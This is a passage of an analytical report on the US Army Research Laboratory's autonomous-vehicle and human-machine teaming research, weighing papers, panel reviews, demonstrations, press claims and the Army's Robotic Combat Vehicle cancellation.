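The order of demonstrations, then interventions, then grading makes sense because each method has a different weakness. Demonstrations quickly produce stable behavior, but a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into trouble, so they include few examples of how to recover from it. Interventions supply those examples but require someone to watch all the time. Grading works even if the person could not do the task, but when a machine acts faster than a person can react, it is hard to tell which action a grade refers to.

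The method also needs a rule for moving from one stage to the next. Waytowich and colleagues suggested switching when the machine reaches a set level of performance, when the supply of human data runs out, or when the machine's actions have a greater "advantage" than the person's. The advantage of action a in state s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the total reward expected after taking that action and V is the total expected from the state in general. The paper was a proposal and included no experiment.

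*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) tested the first two stages. Four participants used a game controller to land a simulated quadrotor drone on a small platform on top of a ground vehicle. A landing was successful if the drone came down within half a meter of the platform's center.

Each participant trained the drone in three ways: by demonstration only, by intervention only, and by demonstration for the first half of the episodes and intervention for the second. A small neural network learned to copy the person's commands by minimizing the average squared difference between its commands and theirs. It updated while the person was still flying or supervising, so corrections took effect quickly. The researchers then tested each network on 100 landings.

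After 20 training episodes, the combined method landed the drone in 90.25% of attempts, compared with 76.25% for demonstration alone. After eight episodes, the figures were 74.75% and 54%. Intervention alone did worst in both cases. Without demonstrations, the drone started with a random policy and behaved more erratically, so it took much longer to reach basic competence. Averaged over all amounts of training, the combined method used about 32% less human data than demonstration alone.

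This evidence is encouraging but weak. Goecks and colleagues reported standard errors of about nine percentage points for both eight-episode results, which is large relative to a gap of 21 points. They reported no significance test. Every participant used all three methods, so practice could have influenced the comparison, depending on the order. The experiment was also entirely in simulation, although the team planned to move to real drones.

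The 2019 panel's more basic objection was that the team had applied its specialty, learning from demonstrations, to a problem that did not require it. Drones usually come with an autopilot, and an engineer could program one to find a landing zone and descend without any machine learning, much as airliners use instrument landing systems. The panel learned that the task had come from the Army, because soldiers were struggling to land a drone on their vehicle by hand. The panel also considered each stage of the cycle familiar from earlier research.

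The experiment's details support the panel, because a little conventional engineering removed most of the difficulty. A hand-written vision program already gave the network the position and apparent size of the landing pad. With all four controls to learn, ordinary reinforcement learning failed even after 1,000 episodes. When the researchers fixed the drone's rate of descent and left only sideways and forward movement to be learned, it reached 100% success after about 500 episodes.

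Goecks and colleagues reasonably presented their work as a general way to combine kinds of teaching rather than as a landing system, but a general method still needs a test on a task that is hard to program. A follow-up, *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019), addressed a different problem, that machines trained by imitation can get worse when they begin to learn from rewards. The new version kept imitation as part of the training objective during reinforcement learning, which avoided the drop and beat competing methods.

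### Minecraft and other games

Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things in a three-dimensional world, was a harder test. In 2021 a team that included Goecks and Waytowich won the BASALT competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The four tasks had no reward function, so the entrants' software had to learn from human feedback. The team's entry also won the award for the most human-like agent, according to *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021).

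The team used human knowledge to divide each task into subtasks and combined learned modules with hand-built ones, because learning everything from people would have required a great deal of data. This is close to the better match between method and problem that the 2019 panel had wanted, although there is no direct evidence that the panel's advice led to it.

The 2022 panel took the win as compelling evidence that ARL's group was a leader in its field. An open competition is better evidence than a comparison with a baseline the laboratory chose itself. But the result concerns how well an agent learned from people, and does not show whether a person and the agent would work well together or whether a soldier without programming skills could produce the hand-built part. The panel wondered whether such an agent might fit its trainers' preferences too closely. It also noted that people might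 give bad training data, through poor performance or on purpose, which would be a real concern for any system that soldiers retrain during a war.

Another project, with the University of Arizona, used an obstacle-avoidance game called Busy Bee. The researchers tracked 60 people every day for more than six months as they played alongside an AI agent. They used inverse reinforcement learning to describe each player's behavior with a simple grid of places that attract or repel the player. The 2022 panel was impressed by the data and thought the models might help designers build agents that anticipate what a teammate will do.

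Most teaming studies last an hour or two, so six months of daily play is unusual and could show how people's habits around a machine develop. But the agent never adapted to the players, so the data can show how people adjust to a fixed machine but not how the two adjust to each other, which matters more for HAT. The panel does not say who the players were or how accurately the models predicted their moves.

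ARL also showed the panel Super MegaTeTRIS, in which one person plays ten games of Tetris at once with help from an AI. The task resembles that of a soldier in charge of several robots. The panel asked for an analysis of when and why players take control from the AI, and for a plan to test the idea with real Army hardware. These game projects were part of ARL's wider human research, though the Minecraft work fits HAT's interest in human-guided learning.

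### The panels' overall judgments

In 2019 the National Academies' panel noted that much of the research it saw used college students rather than military personnel, and suggested recruiting more soldiers, or at least students in officer training. College students may be adequate for studying perception or basic learning, but they are a poor substitute for soldiers in studies of how a trained crew divides its work, as the difference between the two Fort Benning crews suggests. The panel also found the work uneven in quality and thought that much of the teaming research repeated earlier ideas under new names.

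The 2022 panel was much more positive. It judged ARL's research on human-system teams "clearly in the lead, nationally if not internationally". But it also found that presenters from that group had used statistical tests unsuited to their data, and it doubted that the group had enough expertise in statistics and research design to make full use of its laboratories. The panel's praise is therefore more convincing for ARL's facilities, research questions and ambitions than for its experimental findings.

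The panel also found that the group working on Minecraft and on guiding machines was sometimes unclear about what counted as good or bad teamwork, and it wanted explicit measures. It thought the group's researchers were testing their software on real hardware too late, which allows errors to build up unnoticed. For example, ARL had simulated military vehicles rolling over on different kinds of terrain but had apparently not checked the simulations against real vehicles.

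There are some signs that ARL has responded to the 2019 panel's criticisms. The panel had complained that researchers chose one measure of communication without showing that it was the most promising, and Baker's survey two years later compared 11. The augmented-reality project consulted soldiers about their needs. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) has co-authors from ARL and the Army's Mission Command Battle Lab at Fort Leavenworth, which fits the panel's advice to involve more military people. But running experiments with soldiers is harder than consulting them, and HAT's central claim still needs a controlled comparison of soldier crews with and without autonomous teammates.

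## Demonstrations, stated outcomes and outside reviews

When ARL demonstrated its robots to visiting outside experts, the robots mostly worked, though on fairly easy ground. The Army has made broader claims in its own announcements but has given no measurements. ARL also hoped to supply software for the Army's next combat vehicles, but the Army canceled the robotic one in 2025.

### The 2023 demonstrations

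In September 2023 a National Academies panel spent three days reviewing ARL's military information sciences. Four of ARL's five planned demonstrations worked. The panel did not identify the one that failed, but it commended the teams for having backup plans when glitches occurred.

The AIMM demonstration took place at R2C2, a former munitions test site that ARL reopened for robotics in 2021, according to DVIDS's *Unmanned, unmatched*. A vehicle drove from a starting point to a goal in the woods and showed that it could map its surroundings. The panel noted that the demonstration did not include significantly uneven terrain. Driving between trees on fairly level ground mainly tests whether the software can recognize obstacles and plan a path around them, while rough ground also requires it to judge slopes, ruts and grip. The panel's account does not give the distance, the speed or the number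 of times a person had to intervene.

In another demonstration, a ground vehicle and a four-legged robot traveled to a mock town and mapped it together. A third showed a map server that combines data from many moving machines to update maps quickly. The panel considered the server promising because existing maps of power lines and towers are too inaccurate to keep low-flying aircraft from hitting them. However, none of the other projects the panel reviewed seemed to be using the server's data yet. The last two demonstrations covered movement through complex terrain and energy sharing between drones and ground vehicles.

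A successful demonstration shows that the hardware and software can work together, which is useful to know because so many of ARL's experiments took place in simulators, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Even a robot that fails on more than a quarter of its trips, as the simulated Warthog did in the speed-map experiment, would pass most single demonstrations. ARL would need about 30 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than one time in ten. Each demonstration also involved a different system, so four successes in five demonstrations don't amount to an 80% success rate.

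The panel was more critical of demonstrations in which people talked to robots. The National Academies' report concludes that these were unrealistic given the current or near-future abilities of the robots at R2C2. The researchers had used simplified simulations rather than real robots or the simulators that ARL's robotics researchers used. This avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is turning a soldier's general goal into a specific sequence of actions that the robot's sensors and motors can carry out. The panel recommended closer cooperation between ARL's language and robotics researchers.

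### The panel's view of the whole portfolio

A panel that sees dozens of projects can notice gaps between them that a paper or demonstration about one project cannot reveal. But it cannot check individual results in three days of presentations, posters and demonstrations.

ARL had grouped the work under three themes: "look farther" (sensing), "think faster" (reasoning) and "act smarter" (mostly robots). The panel judged the robotics theme, which is closest to AIMM, to be "on par with leading funding agency work". It was less impressed by some of the reasoning work. Outside teams funded by ARL had produced leading research there, but the laboratory's own projects were narrower, "not always groundbreaking", and at risk of relying on outdated methods. These judgments are about research quality and do not show that a vehicle is ready for use.

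The panel found that researchers were working in "discipline-specific silos". One group planned missions and another planned robots' movements, and a presentation on movement planning left out the mission. That is a problem for AIMM because whether a position gives an advantage depends on the unit's mission. The panel also wanted a ground navigation project to use the map server, which could give a robot data on terrain beyond the range of its sensors. These findings are awkward for ARL because its essential research programs are supposed to bring disciplines together.

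The robotics theme emphasized teams of many robots, but the multi-robot demonstrations used only two, fewer than the four robotic vehicles in the platoon concept that INFORMS matches. The panel acknowledged that each real robot needs money and technical support, while adding robots to a simulation costs almost nothing. It still recommended field experiments with more robots and more people, because larger teams may interact in ways that simulations miss.

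The panel thought robustness was important to almost every project, but researchers had formally considered it in only some of them. One good example was a project on robots that get back on their feet after falling, which ARL had tested on real hardware. The panel was more worried about systems trained on synthetic data (artificially generated images or sensor readings). It warned that these systems could "fail miserably" in the real world and noted that few researchers had compared synthetic with real data.

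The panel also found that ARL was doing too little research on machines that explain their decisions. For example, it wanted a vehicle to be able to explain why it had been out of contact. One language project's stated goal was better explainability, but the panel did not think this followed directly from the work.

This finding conflicts with one of AIMM's stated aims. In 2020 Fossaceca told the Army Research Laboratory's press office that autonomy in the next combat vehicle would clearly explain its suggestions so that a soldier could approve them or intervene. Without an explanation, a soldier who sees the vehicle avoid a meadow cannot tell whether it has detected mud or misclassified the grass. Three years later, the panel called explanation "understudied".

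That may be too harsh on the laboratory as a whole, because the panel was not reviewing ARL's human research, which includes Jessie Chen's work on interfaces that display a machine's reasoning. But an interface can only display reasons that the planning software supplies. Some of the navigation methods could supply them fairly easily. For example, a planner that scores terrain with a separate weight for each surface can report which surface made it reject a route. The laboratory still has to turn such scores into explanations that soldiers can use, and test whether those explanations lead to better decisions.

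### The Army's statements in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Army Research Laboratory described several advances by AIMM and HAT. Udam Silva, AIMM's manager, said its vehicles could now drive "through dense vegetation at operational speeds". This would be a big improvement on the 2023 demonstration. But Silva gave no speed, distance or success rate, and "operational" could mean walking pace for a robot that accompanies infantry or much faster for one that escorts tanks. In the 2026 field experiments with ARL's Phoenix software, the robot went no faster than a slow jog.

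AIMM researcher Phil Osteen said that ARL had demonstrated real-time, two-way communication between people and robots in ordinary language. ARL had combined generative AI with robots so that the robots could report battle damage, among other things. If the researchers used real robots, they made progress on the problem the panel identified in 2023. The announcement does not give how often the robots misunderstood an order or reported damage incorrectly.

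HAT contributed tools for planning, running and reviewing missions. Soldiers can load a plan into any vehicle with the right equipment. The software lines up video, position and timing data from the robot to help them trace a deviation. They can then correct the robot's behavior with human-guided machine learning. The tools partly address the panel's concern about explanation, but soldiers have to use the data to work out why the robot acted as it did, because the system doesn't explain decisions as it makes them. ARL did not report an experiment on whether soldiers find errors faster with the tools.

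The announcement gave no figures for these three claims or for a fourth, about joint work with Overland AI on driving over difficult terrain. Press statements are good evidence of what a laboratory is working on and what its managers are willing to claim in public, but poor evidence of typical performance, because press offices choose successes and readers cannot tell whether a result came from the best run or an average one.

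On September 10, 2026, the Army Research Laboratory published *Army scientists reveal integration, communication advancements in autonomy innovations for the future Soldier*, about its Autonomy and Robotics Day two weeks earlier. Vance reported that the work on show included robot swarms, target detection and technology that lets soldiers direct teams of air and ground robots.

*Pa. Guard drone team participates in Robotics and Autonomy Showcase* (Rhen, 2026) describes an exhibit by two members of the Pennsylvania National Guard, who presented a small drone with a robotic arm that recovers downed drones for repair or intelligence work. ARL had helped to improve the drone's autonomous flight, raise the frame rate of its AI-enabled video and make its landing legs lighter and stronger. The article gives no measurements of these improvements, but the project is an example of ARL working on a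 problem that soldiers had chosen themselves. One of the soldiers hoped that the officials and companies present would want to take the drone into its next phase of development. The event was therefore partly promotional, which is a reason to be careful about treating it as a test.

### From ARL's software to Army vehicles

In 2020, Fossaceca planned to pass AIMM's results to the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, the part of DEVCOM that develops vehicles. The center could then build them into the Next Generation Combat Vehicle program. SARA's rule that partners must use ARL's stack was meant to make such transfers easier.

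The vehicle center has its own software, the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK). DVIDS's *ARC's focus on partnering brings about faster ground vehicle solutions* describes it as a library of tested, compatible packages that collects the results of government-funded research on off-road driving. Like ARL's stack, it uses the Robot Operating System, so moving code between the two should be feasible.

Engineers from ARL and the vehicle center have worked together. *Army, West Point hit milestone with robotics project* (Aliotta, 2022) describes how ARL and the US Military Academy helped the center put a light version of RTK on four legged robots. The project aimed to make infantry platoons at least ten times as effective. But the software was the vehicle center's, so the project does not show adoption of ARL's stack. It is unclear how much of ARL's code, if any, ended up in RTK.

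The most obvious use for such software was in the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), an unmanned vehicle that would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), soldiers in other vehicles would control it at first. The Army hoped that better navigation and AI would eventually let one operator control several. The Army originally wanted light, medium and heavy versions, but by 2024 it had settled on a single design and planned to give the first ones to a unit in fiscal year 2028.

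The software was a problem. After the Army assessed off-road autonomy in June 2024, Major General Glenn Dean, then in charge of buying ground combat systems, said that industry was "nowhere near where people think", according to Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*. He added that the evaluations up to then had not been truly off-road: "We're talking trails and unimproved road conditions."

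Dean made these remarks less than a year before Silva's claim about dense vegetation. Both could be right, because Dean was talking about industry's software and Silva about a research program's best results. Dean's assessment is still a useful check on Silva's because Dean had to decide what to buy.

The Congressional Research Service cited reports that even optimistic Army leaders thought RTK was not yet good enough and expected soldiers to use the first robots only for limited missions. The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned why the Army was still paying for its own autonomy software and suggested it work more with industry.

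In March 2025 companies learned that Textron Systems had won the RCV competition, but the Army never signed the expected contract. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* quotes Dean's May email to staff: "RCV will stop development. The future of the robotic software program is unknown." Army sources said the service did not want to depend on one vendor and pay almost $3 million per vehicle. Two senior defense officials confirmed the cancellation in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*.

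Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle* reports that Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision "a real mistake" and asked the Army secretary to review it. The decision apparently stood, because Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* still described the vehicle as canceled in November 2026. The cancellation removed the vehicle that most needed ARL's research, but the stated reasons were cost and buying strategy, so it is not evidence that the research failed.

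The rest of the Next Generation Combat Vehicle effort has had mixed results. The U.S. Army announced the end of production for the M10 Booker, a light tank, in *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles* (2025). The XM30, meant to replace the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, is still going ahead. Ceder's *The Lynx XM30 is making its case* (2026) reports that one of the two competing companies announced in September 2026 that it had delivered a prototype, and that soldiers were trying it out by October. It is not clear whether the XM30 will use any of ARL's autonomy software.

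The Army has turned to commercial self-driving software that can work on many kinds of vehicle. Army Times reported that in 2025 the Army awarded $15.5 million to Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI to automate its Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier. The companies had to deliver prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026.

The Army has also reorganized the offices that buy such systems, creating an autonomy acquisition office in November 2025 and moving it to a different portfolio the following May, according to Breaking Defense's *Army makes new tweaks to acquisition portfolios, realigns autonomy office*. These changes probably make it harder for a research team to know who its customer will be.

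Overland AI is the best evidence that ARL's work has reached the field, though it did so more through people and experience than through code. ARL said in April 2026 that it gave Byron Boots and his students data, access to its sensors and software, and experiments on difficult terrain before he co-founded the company. ARL and Overland AI also ran a field experiment together in June 2024.

Much of the later development took place in RACER, an off-road driving program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2021. Army engineers used a heavy RACER vehicle to demonstrate breaching, or clearing a path through obstacles, in October 2025. DARPA considers the software ready to hand over to military programs and commercial users, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*.

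The company's founders differ on how much credit ARL deserves. Boots said in 2023 that ARL had "often led the way" by setting hard off-road problems and paying for early research, which RACER then helped turn into a working prototype. Stephanie Bonk, the company's president, told Army Times that before RACER "there really was no focus on navigating through unstructured terrain". Bonk's statement is too strong, since ARL's robotics alliance had been working on the problem for years. Boots's version is more plausible, but he is a longtime partner of the laboratory. Neither founder identified a specific ARL method or module in the company's product.
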